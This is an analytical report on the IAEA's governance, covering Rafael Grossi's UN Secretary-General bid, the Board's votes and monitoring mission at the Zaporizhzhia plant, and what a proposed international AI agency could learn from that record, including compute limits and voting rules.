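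An acting head who wants the permanent job, or an incumbent seeking another term, has an advantage because he can show governments how he would run the agency. But he also needs their votes while he is supervising inspections of their countries. Grossi won his second term by acclamation in 2023, but his campaign for another post has made this problem more visible.

### Grossi's campaign to lead the UN

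Argentina nominated Grossi to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General from January 2027. According to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026), he said in London in May 2026 that the UN was absent from the settlement of major wars. He also said his own experience showed that an international official could play a part. He had made several trips to Tehran and arranged a local ceasefire at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

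The Security Council recommends a candidate for secretary-general to the UN General Assembly. In secret straw polls, Council members say whether they encourage or discourage each candidate or have no opinion. A candidate needs nine votes in favour and no veto from the five permanent members. In the eighth poll, early in November, Grossi was second with nine in favour, four against and two without an opinion. In the tenth, on 30 November, he had seven votes in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members, according to the AP report in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

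All fifteen members used identical ballots in the eighth poll, so it did not show how many permanent members opposed Grossi. In the tenth, the five permanent members used red ballots. Only two of them, China and Russia, are not Western, so at least one of the United States, Britain and France must have discouraged him. Analysts quoted in Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) had expected China and Russia to be his main problem because he was so closely aligned with Washington.

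The Council had still not agreed on anyone by 4 December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said most diplomats were now focusing on Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates. If the Council does not choose someone by the end of the year, new candidates may enter and a senior UN official may have to act as caretaker, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

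### Can a candidate be independent?

All five permanent members of the Security Council also sit on the IAEA's Board, and Grossi has to report on matters in which they have a direct interest. The United States has bombed sites under safeguards, and Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant. During his campaign for UN secretary-general, each of the five could also veto his candidacy, which gave him reason to avoid offending any of them, even if none asked for a favour. In April, The Standard's *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) noted that he had spent years trying to keep all five on his side. Grossi stayed in his post, while Grynspan, a rival candidate who heads the UN's trade and development body, said she was stepping back from her duties until September to avoid conflicts of interest.

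On 18 November, two days before the ninth straw poll, the dispute turned to a specific appointment. Grossi had proposed Alexei Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's industrial and nuclear safety regulator, as one of his deputies. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov for his part in Russia's attempts to legitimise its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. According to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026), Ukraine's foreign minister linked the choice to Grossi's UN candidacy and demanded that he withdraw it. Greenpeace wrote to the Board that giving Russia a senior post would seriously damage the agency's independence.

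Grossi answered that staff appointments were his responsibility, that he judged candidates on technical ability, and that he was appointing a professional "who happens to be Russian". He denied acting for political reasons, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Grossi Denies Political Motive Behind Appointing Russian Official as IAEA Deputy Head* (2026). Ukraine tried to challenge the appointment at the Board's closing meeting, but a Russian diplomat said it had already taken effect, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Grossi appoints Russian specialist as his deputy*.

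Ferapontov's post, head of the nuclear energy department, is the one Russia insisted on keeping in 2009. Amano planned to put another Russian in it then, when he was not running for any other office. This makes it less likely that Grossi offered Moscow a new favour to win its vote. That precedent does not explain why he chose an official whom Ukraine had accused of helping the occupation. The secret ballots do not show whether the appointment affected Russia's vote, but Grossi's overall support fell in the polls that followed.

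On the wider charge, Grossi told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that keeping one's independence was the essence of leading any international organisation. According to the Russian newspaper MK, he said he followed the IAEA's Statute and would follow the UN Charter in the same way.

His reports on Iran partly support him. Western powers used them as material for resolutions that Russia and China opposed, so he is unlikely to have written them to win over those two countries, which can each veto his candidacy. Iran accuses him of giving Israel an excuse to attack, while other critics say he has gone too far in trying to make deals with Tehran. But readers cannot tell from published reports what he decided not to say, or whether he softened a criticism to win a vote. His mild remark in August about America's withheld UN payments may have been his honest opinion, but his candidacy gave people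 a reason to doubt it.

Grossi could have reduced the doubt by stepping aside during the campaign, as Grynspan did for part of hers. But the agency would then have had an acting head during a war in Iran, and the Board would probably have argued over who that should be. A two-term limit would not have helped, since Grossi is already in his second term and was seeking a different post. The Board could make future Directors General promise not to seek another international office until some time after they leave, though this might discourage ambitious candidates.

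### The succession in 2027

Grossi's term ends in December 2027. If the Board still follows its 1991 timetable, the process opened in September 2026 and nominations are due early in 2027. The Board would then appoint a Director General in June, and the General Conference would approve the appointment in September. No government appears to have announced a candidate by early December 2026. If the Security Council did choose Grossi for UN Secretary-General, the Board would need an acting head by January and would probably hold a faster contest, as it did in 2019. Otherwise, he could seek a third term.

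If the appointment comes in June, the Board that took office in September 2026 will make it. Western states and their allies hold 16 seats on that Board and other countries hold 19, assuming that the designated members are the same as in the previous year except that Argentina has replaced Brazil. If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so neither group could elect one alone, and twelve votes from either would be enough to block the other's candidate.

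## The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia has kept its designated seat on the Board throughout its war against Ukraine, and since March 2022 its forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, on the Dnipro river, the largest in Europe. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). But fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops, so the plant still needs electricity from outside to run its cooling pumps. If the outside supply and the emergency generators failed together for long enough, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material.

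The Statute gives the Board no direct remedy for Russia's occupation of the plant. The Board can find that a state has breached its own safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran. But the agreement that covers Zaporizhzhia is Ukraine's, and Russia is not a party to it, so the Board cannot make the same finding against Russia over the plant. It can condemn the occupation and ask Russia to leave.

### Seven resolutions in the Board

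On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland and Canada asked for an emergency Board meeting, according to the Polish government (2022). Russian troops had already taken Chornobyl, the site of the 1986 accident. On 3 March the Board called on Russia to stop all actions at Chornobyl "and any other nuclear facility in Ukraine". Its resolution, published by the IAEA as *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), did not name Zaporizhzhia. Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant that night and controlled it by morning.

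The Board returned to the subject in September, after a summer of shelling around the plant. This time it named Zaporizhzhia and deplored the presence there of Russian soldiers and staff from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. In October President Putin declared the plant Russian property. In a text adopted on 17 November (IAEA 2022), the Board rejected this claim, objected to the detention of Ukrainian staff, and told Russia to withdraw its "military and other personnel", which included Rosatom's.

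| Date | Main point | For–against–abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Stop all actions at Ukraine's nuclear sites | 26–2–5 | China, Russia |
| 15 September 2022 | Stop all actions at Zaporizhzhia so that Ukraine can regain control | 26–2–7 | China, Russia |
| 17 November 2022 | Withdraw all personnel and drop the claim of ownership | 24–2–7 | China, Russia |
| March 2024 | Return the plant to Ukraine immediately | 20–2–12 | China, Russia |
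| 12 December 2024 | Attacks on the power grid threaten nuclear safety | 22–2–10 | China, Russia |
| 5 March 2026 | The same warning, repeated | 20–4–10 | China, Niger, Russia, United States |

The table leaves out a resolution of July 2024, which condemned a strike on a children's hospital in Kyiv.

The Board had the same 35 members for its votes in March and September 2022, and few changed position. Deccan Herald (2022) listed India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam as abstaining in March, with Mexico and Burundi absent. In September the same five abstained, joined by Burundi and Egypt, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia* (2022). Egypt had therefore dropped its support and Mexico had added its own, so the number of votes in favour was the same after six months of occupation and shelling.

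By November the Board had new elected members. Kenya, Namibia and Saudi Arabia now abstained, along with India, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. Burundi and Libya did not vote (Interfax, 2022). Support had fallen to 20 votes by March 2024, when Ukraine held an elected seat and could vote for the resolution.

In December 2024, after Russian strikes on substations connected to three of its nuclear plants, Ukraine proposed a milder draft resolution that did not mention Russia. A Radio Liberty editor quoted in UNN's *IAEA adopted a resolution submitted by Ukraine on security of energy infrastructure* said the drafters hoped to win broad support, including China's, but China voted against it. The text got two more votes than the one in March, but the Conference had filled eleven Board seats in between, so the softer wording may not explain the increase.

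In March 2026 the United States opposed a Board resolution on Ukraine for the first time, although the text was weaker than earlier ones, Murphy reported. The American delegation said it still supported the agency's work in Ukraine but called the resolution "unnecessary" and unhelpful to peace. President Trump was then pressing Ukraine to accept a quick settlement. The resolution still passed easily.

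### The General Conference, and Russia's answer

Since 2023 the General Conference has also passed a resolution every September calling on Russia to return the plant. The 2024 resolution had 52 sponsors and received 65 votes, according to 112.ua's *IAEA demands de-occupation of ZNPP and its return under Ukraine's control*. In 2025 the vote was 62 to 7, with 46 abstentions. In 2026, when the Conference failed to agree on its five traditional resolutions, the resolution on Ukraine received 63 votes. In a separate joint statement, 49 countries and the EU demanded the release of detained plant staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha*. Ukraine's foreign minister named three of the detainees and said that one, Serhiy Korzh, had been in captivity since 2022.

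Each side describes these votes in the way that suits it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (2025) called the 62 votes "an absolute majority". They were a majority of the 115 delegations that voted or abstained, but only about a third of the agency's members, so Russia's foreign ministry was right in 2026 to say that most delegations had not supported the text. Its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, was less accurate in March 2022, when he said in Interfax's *Russian rep criticizes IAEA resolution on Ukraine's nuclear safety* that countries with more than half of mankind had refused to support the Board. The nine countries that did not vote yes had about 44% of the world's population, most of it in China and India.

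Russia objects on legal grounds that the agency has exceeded its technical mandate. World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia* reports that Russia also considers any call to return the plant, or to put it under international control, an infringement of its sovereignty. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry declared the latest General Conference resolution legally void and said Russia would not carry out any of it, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper in *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026).

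Part of this objection is easy to answer, because nuclear safety is among the agency's functions and inspectors cannot freely check nuclear material in a plant full of soldiers. Who owns the plant is further from a technical agency's business. When the Board addressed ownership in November 2022, it relied on a judgement that the wider UN membership had already made. The General Assembly had passed a resolution rejecting Russia's annexations the month before.

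### Pillars, a zone and principles

Rafael Grossi took a different approach from the start. On 2 March 2022, the day before the Board's first vote, he set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety and security in wartime:

1. Reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security systems work at all times.
3. Staff can do their jobs and make decisions free of undue pressure.
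4. The site has a secure power supply from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport can reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work.
7. The site can communicate reliably with the regulator and others.

Grossi derived the pillars from standards the agency had already issued, so neither Russia nor Ukraine could easily reject them. The pillars also gave his staff a fixed list for judging the plant's condition. By September 2022 he had reported that the situation at Zaporizhzhia had compromised all seven.

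That month Grossi also proposed a safety and security protection zone around the plant, and the Board twice endorsed the idea. A zone needs an agreed boundary and a decision about which forces may stay inside it. Ukraine wanted Russian troops and weapons out of the plant, and Russia would not leave. After months of talks, he gave up on a zone in the spring of 2023 and began negotiating how both sides should behave.

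On 30 May 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi put five principles to the UN Security Council. Nobody should attack the plant or fire from it. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to house troops that could launch an attack from it. Nobody should endanger its outside power supply. Both sides should protect its essential equipment from attack and sabotage, and neither should undermine these principles.

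The principles leave out who should control the plant. This made them harder to reject than the zone, but it also limited what they could achieve. Russia said it was already acting in line with them. Ukraine's ambassador said they should have included a demand for Russia to withdraw. Neither government signed anything, and the agency has no penalty for violations.

### What the mission sees

Grossi led the first inspection team across the front line on 1 September 2022, and two of its members stayed behind. The agency has kept a rotating team at Zaporizhzhia ever since and has sent teams to Ukraine's other nuclear sites, as Bandouil noted in *US joins Russia, China in opposing IAEA resolution*. The agency calls the Zaporizhzhia team its Support and Assistance Mission.

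The experts rotate every few weeks. For more than two years they crossed from Ukrainian-held territory, with a Ukrainian escort to the last checkpoint and a Russian one on the other side. On 10 December 2024 a drone hit an agency car during a rotation but injured no one. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2024) blamed Russia, Russia blamed Ukraine, and the agency blamed neither. Fighting then delayed the next rotation for weeks. In March 2025 a replacement team arrived through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty, since foreigners need its permission to enter any part of the country.

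The experts walk through control rooms and reactor buildings, check generators and water levels, measure radiation and note the explosions they hear. They can confirm that a pump is running or that a drone has damaged a roof. But the Russian management decides where they go, and at various times has kept them off reactor roofs and out of parts of the turbine halls. They saw mines between the plant's inner and outer fences, and the Board mentioned the mines in its March 2024 resolution.

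The experts depend on the plant's management for some facts. In October 2026, for example, the agency's statement that the generators' own fuel tanks were full was based on information from the plant. The 2025 Conference resolution, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, asked Russia to give the mission "unrestricted and timely access" and to share information openly. This request strongly suggests that the team did not already have such access and openness.

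### Ceasefires for power lines

Zaporizhzhia had ten outside power lines before the war. In November 2026 it depended on one, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line. On 8 November the plant lost all outside power for the 27th time, and the 16th time that year, according to UA.News' *W elektrowni jądrowej w Zaporożu przywrócono zewnętrzne zasilanie* (2026). It lost all outside power again on 25 November. That made 17 losses in less than eleven months, compared with 11 in almost four years of war up to the end of 2025.

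Since the autumn of 2025, the agency has negotiated local ceasefires so that repair crews can work on the front line. Russia and Ukraine agree on a place and a time, deminers clear the ground, and the crews repair the power line while the agency's experts watch. Each ceasefire covers a small area and does not address who owns the plant. Both sides have a reason to agree, because Russia hopes to run the plant, Ukraine hopes to get it back, and a serious accident would hurt both.

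The arrangement worked well in September 2026. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reports that a ceasefire allowed crews to reconnect the plant, which had run on diesel generators since 20 August. An eighth ceasefire followed in October, but Grossi told the Board on 18 November that within weeks military action had again destroyed the repaired equipment, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider in *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026).

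Another difficulty is that a repair ceasefire protects crews while they work but does not protect the line after they leave. The main 750-kilovolt line, Dniprovska, failed in March 2026, and crews worked on it under a ceasefire in June. The Insider reported that Russia said the repair was complete and Ukraine only had to switch the line on from its side. The power never came back. Grossi said in November that the line had since suffered serious new damage, and that air strikes had prevented crews from restoring it before winter.

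Diesel had also become scarce by then. The long outage in August and September had used up much of the plant's reserve, and the agency knew of no new delivery since March. To save fuel, the managers changed the settings in late September so that only four generators would start automatically. When the power failed on 25 November, those four started, and staff soon shut down two. Staff also turned off the heating, although the temperature had fallen to freezing, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026).

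The agency estimated the next day that the remaining diesel would last more than ten days. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said on 30 November that a ninth ceasefire would begin on 5 December, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Ceasefire Expected on December 5 to Allow for ZNPP Power Line Repairs* (2026). Waiting until then could leave little spare diesel if the repair was slow and no more fuel arrived.

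### Who is responsible for the attacks?

In a post quoted in Mediafax's *AIEA colaborează cu Rusia și Ucraina pentru un armistițiu* (2026), the agency described the November power cut as "reportedly due to military activity". Its updates often use this kind of phrase. In April 2024 drones struck the plant, and one hit the dome over a reactor. The experts confirmed the damage but did not say who had sent the drones. That August they examined a large fire in a cooling tower and could not establish its cause. In both cases Russia and Ukraine accused each other.

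Many Ukrainians think this neutrality protects Russia, which started the war and took the plant by force. If the agency calls on "both sides" to stop, a reader could conclude that both are equally to blame. Euromaidan Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board condemns Russian attacks on Ukraine’s energy grid* gives an example. When missiles and drones hit Ukraine's power grid on 28 November 2024, the agency's press release did not mention Russia. Only Russia was bombarding the grid, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the omission.

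Grossi's public defence is mainly about evidence. He said in April 2024 that the agency would need indisputable proof of where a weapon had come from before it accused anyone. That standard is reasonable for a drone at the plant, which could have come from either army, because his experts have no radar to track it and no power to investigate a battlefield.

The other reason is access, which better explains the silence about attacks on the grid. The mission needs Russia's consent to stay at Zaporizhzhia, and Russia could withdraw that consent after an accusation. Grossi also needs both armies to hold their fire so that repairs can go ahead. His campaign to lead the UN gave critics another motive to suspect, because Russia could veto his candidacy.

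The agency has spoken out more than its critics sometimes suggest. Grossi has confirmed that the agency does not recognise any change in the status of Ukrainian territory. In November 2022 he reported "relentless levels of stress and pressure" on the plant's operators as Russia tried to take control. That autumn Russia accused Ukraine of preparing "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Ukraine invited inspectors to three locations, and they found no sign of this. The agency published the result, and the Board called Russia's allegations unfounded. Inspectors could check that claim themselves, but they usually cannot tell who fired a drone.

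Russia accuses the agency's governing bodies of bias because their resolutions condemn the occupation but not Ukrainian attacks. Russia says Ukrainian forces regularly strike the plant and the nearby town of Energodar, where most of the staff live. Workers have died in the fighting, including one in a drone attack on 9 November 2026. Grossi has not blamed Ukraine for such attacks either, so his restraint sometimes protects Ukraine too.

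Governments on the Board can make the accusation themselves. In November 2022 the UK government (2022) cited Grossi's latest report as an independent assessment and called Russia "solely responsible" for the danger. This division of labour has worked tolerably well, but it would work better if the agency published more of the physical evidence its experts collect, such as drone fragments, so that readers could draw their own conclusions. The agency should also name the attacker where nobody seriously disputes the facts. When it omits an obvious fact to keep one government's cooperation, outsiders find it harder to trust the agency on facts they cannot check.

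### Control and the plans to restart

In early December 2026 Russia still controlled the plant and Rosatom still ran it. Likhachev said on 29 September that he had approved a plan to restart the reactors once the military danger had fallen, but gave no date. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, reported that the reactors would start in stages.

Restarting the plant under present conditions would make it much more dangerous. A recently running reactor needs far more cooling than one shut down for years, so operators would have less time to respond if the power failed. Cooling water is also a problem because the reservoir that supplied the plant drained after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023. Likhachev himself has said that the Dniprovska line needs power from territory that Ukraine controls, so a restart may require Ukrainian cooperation as well as less fighting along the front.

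An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have restarted the plant under the agency's supervision and divided its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. That would have given the agency a far larger task than watching repairs, at a plant both governments claim to own. Russia had already rejected international control in 2024, and no such arrangement was in place by late 2026.

### Votes and presence

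The Board's votes did not get Russia to leave the plant or release the detained staff. They did record that a majority of governors rejected Russia's claim of ownership, which made it harder for Russia to present the occupation as settled. They also gave Grossi public support for keeping a team at the plant. The clearest practical gain came during the emergency session of December 2024, when Grossi and Ukraine's energy minister agreed on another visit to the substations that supply the country's nuclear plants, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2024). Experts began the visit five days after the vote, but the agreement did not depend on the resolution.

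The mission has done more for the plant's safety. Without it, the outside world would have to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts of every explosion, and the repair crews would have no neutral observer whom both armies accept. Nobody can show that it has prevented an accident, since the reactors are cold and the generators have so far started when needed. The mission has not stopped the attacks, and in 2026 the power failed more often than in all the earlier years of the war combined.

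Russia has let the mission stay even though the Board has adopted six resolutions since the experts arrived. In 2024 its foreign ministry even thanked Grossi for his efforts while rejecting the Board's demands. Governments can therefore condemn Russia in the Board without the experts losing access, at least as long as the experts don't make the accusation themselves. Nobody knows whether Russia would expel them if they did, because Grossi has never tried it.

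## What an AI agency could take from this record

Most proposals for an international AI agency cover its tasks in more detail than who would vote on them. The main exception is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge. Judging by the IAEA's record, joint control would avoid some of the IAEA Board's problems and make others worse.

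### What the proposals say about who decides

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of body: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets standards and monitors compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Only the standards organisation resembles the IAEA. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states instead of companies. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified states and could deny those states chips, so the penalty would not depend on the UN Security Council.

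Later proposals followed the IAEA more closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Belfield suggested an International AI Agency modelled on it and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted the United Nations to convene an agency by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China. If those two governments wrote the first draft alone, they would have the same advantage as the states that wrote the IAEA's Statute.

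MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more detailed. It proposes an Executive Council of governments and a technical body with its own Director-General.

| | IAEA | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | A Board of 35 states | A Council of the United States and China, which can add others |
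| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority of those voting | Consensus |
| Veto | None | Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions |
| Role of other members | Elect 22 Board members; approve the budget and the Director General | May join Council debates if invited |
| Chief executive | The Board appoints and the General Conference approves; four years, no limit on terms | The Council appoints and can recall; four years, renewable once |
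| Regular budget | Assessed on all members | Assessed on Council members |

Scher and colleagues say the Council in their proposed treaty emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but it is closer to a UN Security Council with two members. They argue that the treaty would be easier to adapt if few governments had to agree to each change, and that no agreement would work without both leading AI powers. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

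China has meanwhile founded a body on the opposite principle. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the next day that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It plans to share technology, align national strategies and run joint projects, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). These plans resemble the IAEA's technical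 cooperation more than its inspections.

### The seat formula applied to AI

An AI agency could copy Article VI of the IAEA's Statute to try to avoid choosing between a two-member board and one that seats every member. The ten states most advanced in AI would get seats first. If any of the Statute's eight areas had none of those ten states, its most advanced state in AI would also get a seat. The membership would elect the rest of the Board.

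The result depends on how "advanced" is measured. Two reports from 2025 offer possible measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, estimated each country's share of computing power in a sample covering perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted the notable AI models that each country produced in 2024. AI changes so fast that the order of countries below the top two has probably shifted since.

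| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI supercomputing power, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% between them |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | France 3; Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea 1 each |

Ranking countries by their number of models fills only seven of the ten worldwide seats. Every other country has a score of zero, so the ranking can't be used to fill the other three. Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific would each have a seat for their most advanced member, but their members are also all tied at zero. Israel would get a worldwide seat even though it belongs to no area.

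Ranking countries by computing power fills all ten seats, but the eight countries below China would each average little more than 1% of the total, so one large new data centre could lift a country several places. The United Arab Emirates, which has no model in the 2024 count, would probably rank high because American companies are helping to build a very large data-centre campus there. Israel or Canada might drop out. Both lists include the United States and China, whose seats nobody would dispute, but they differ on the seats that governments would fight over.

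It is also unclear which country a data centre's computing power should count towards, a question that seldom arises with nuclear reactors. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a data centre could count towards the country it stands in, its owner's country or its customers' country.

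Article VI also rewards the production of source materials. The closest equivalent in AI is making chips, which would favour Taiwan, the main producer, and the Netherlands, which makes essential equipment for chip factories. China would not accept Taiwan as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets IAEA inspectors into Taiwan's reactors, but Taiwan would then be subject to inspections without having a vote.

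The formula's biggest omission is companies, which own most of the leading models and the computers that train them. A government on the Board would have to force its own companies to obey the agency's rules, and might know less about the latest models than those companies do. The IAEA met a mild form of this problem in the 1990s, when Germany and Brazil worried about inspections of private industry. If companies had votes, they would judge their own compliance. They could attend without a vote, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that industry might capture a regulator.

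### A Board split between Washington and Beijing

If an AI agency copied the IAEA's voting rules, the United States and China would often vote on opposite sides, and one would lose. The IAEA's record here is fairly encouraging. China and Russia have voted against every resolution on Iran since 2020, yet they have stayed in the agency and kept working through it. The Board could keep making decisions because both countries had guaranteed seats and no member had a veto.

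But those votes were about a third country. The IAEA has never had to enforce full safeguards on the United States, Russia or China, because the NPT lets them keep nuclear weapons and they choose which civilian plants inspectors may see. An AI agency's most important inspections would take place in the two countries that dominate the field. The nearest nuclear precedent is the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Scher and colleagues note that each government checked the other directly under the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles.

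This suggests splitting the work, with the United States and China inspecting each other under a bilateral treaty and an agency with a wider board inspecting everyone else. Other governments would resent the double standard, as many resent the NPT's. But they would have a reason to accept it if they feared the American and Chinese AI programmes more than they minded being inspected.

Smaller powers would probably abstain often on an AI board, as eleven IAEA governors did over Syria in 2011. The United States and its allies held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA Board in 2025–26. Suppose an AI board had the same members, and those 14 voted for a resolution against China while five members voted against it and 16 abstained. The resolution would pass with the support of only 40% of the board. It would be valid, but China could plausibly say that most governments on the board had not backed it.

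Countries might also abstain from an AI vote more because of trade than because they doubt the evidence. The United States and China are already recruiting partners. China invited the European Commission to join WAICO after the EU had signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026). A country that buys American chips and rents computing power to Chinese companies could lose business whichever way it votes.

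### What would count as a breach

The IAEA has never defined non-compliance, so the Board has argued over the word for two decades. MIRI's draft sets numerical limits to try to avoid this. It bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Countries would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility.

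The limit on chips outside monitored sites helps enforce the limit on operations. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed they would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer trying to break the ban in secret would need far more unmonitored chips than the rules allow.

Governments could still disagree over how to count. The draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. A company might ask to run five rounds of such training on one model, each using 9 × 10²² operations. Its government could say all five are legal because each is below the limit. A rival government could add them up to 4.5 × 10²³ and call the plan an obvious evasion. Each round would need both inspectors' approval, so the dispute would start before any training did, and one power's inspector could hold up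 the other's company.

The limits would also go out of date quickly, because better methods let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The IAEA had years to negotiate the Additional Protocol after Iraq, but an AI agency would have to act faster. MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change limits immediately in an emergency, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is a sensible way to act quickly. But both governments would still have to agree to keep the change, and a tighter limit would often hurt one more than the other.

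### The chief executive and the inspectors' money

A candidate for IAEA Director General needs a two-thirds majority of the Board, so one great power cannot block an appointment alone. Under MIRI's draft, the initial Council would have two members, the United States and China, and either could block an appointment. Amano won in 2009 because one government that had opposed him abstained, but a council of two has no other member to break a deadlock. The two countries might leave the post empty or settle for someone too weak to challenge either of them.

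The Director-General would need both governments' support for a second term. This would make it hard for one power to control the post, but it would also give the Director-General strong reasons not to report bad news about either. Grossi's campaign to lead the UN has already raised similar doubts about his independence. The head of an AI agency who could change training limits overnight would have more power to annoy the two governments than Grossi has.

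Relying on donors would probably be more dangerous for an AI agency than it has been for the IAEA. Voluntary contributions to the IAEA have mostly influenced which projects go ahead, and there is little sign that they have changed inspectors' findings. An AI agency's most likely donors would include the companies it inspects, since they have the money, computing power and specialists it would need. Borrowed staff and free access to models could save the agency a lot of money, but inspectors who expected to work for those companies later might be reluctant to criticise them.

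### Is the nuclear comparison sound?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the most basic objection to an "IAEA for AI", which is that nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities the way IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and find traces of uranium. Without a solution to this, the paper argues, the new agency would copy the institution but lack the kind of knowledge that makes the IAEA's judgements credible.

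Supporters usually answer that inspectors can count chips, because advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues admit that they would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but they use computing power as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. The IAEA also started with a stand-in, counting nuclear material rather than bombs.

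The answer works better for finding chips than for checking what they do. Uranium in a sealed drum stays as the inspector left it, but a declared chip can run a permitted model and later train a banned one, so inspectors need to monitor the chip's use continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that technology for this, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, does not yet exist in a form good enough for regulators. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. That might work at a few large sites, but it would be costly and would expose companies' secrets.

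Finished models are even harder to control, because a developer who has published a model cannot recall the copies, whereas an inspector can ask a country to return nuclear material. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more computing than their proposed limit, and anyone could download many of them. They accept that governments could not stop people using these models, and propose only to limit further training.

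Other critics accept the comparison but think the IAEA is a poor model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the Board's finding against Iran in 2025 came years after the violations. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that powerful states can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions, and that a country can leave the treaty, as North Korea did. These criticisms are fair, and a delay of years would be worse in AI than in nuclear work. But they are reasons to change the Board's procedures as well as reasons to abandon the model. The IAEA did detect Iran's undeclared work, and most of the delay came from governments deciding what to do about it.

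### Can better rules help?

An agency could persuade AI powers to join by giving them more votes, but computing power is so concentrated that under ordinary weighted voting, only the United States' vote would affect the result. The table uses shares of computing power of 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

| What a decision needs | Can the US pass it alone? | Can the US block it alone? | Can China block it alone? |
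|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of states | No | No | No |
| More than half of computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60% of computing power and a majority of states | No | Yes | No |
| More than 85% of computing power and a majority of states | No | Yes | Yes |

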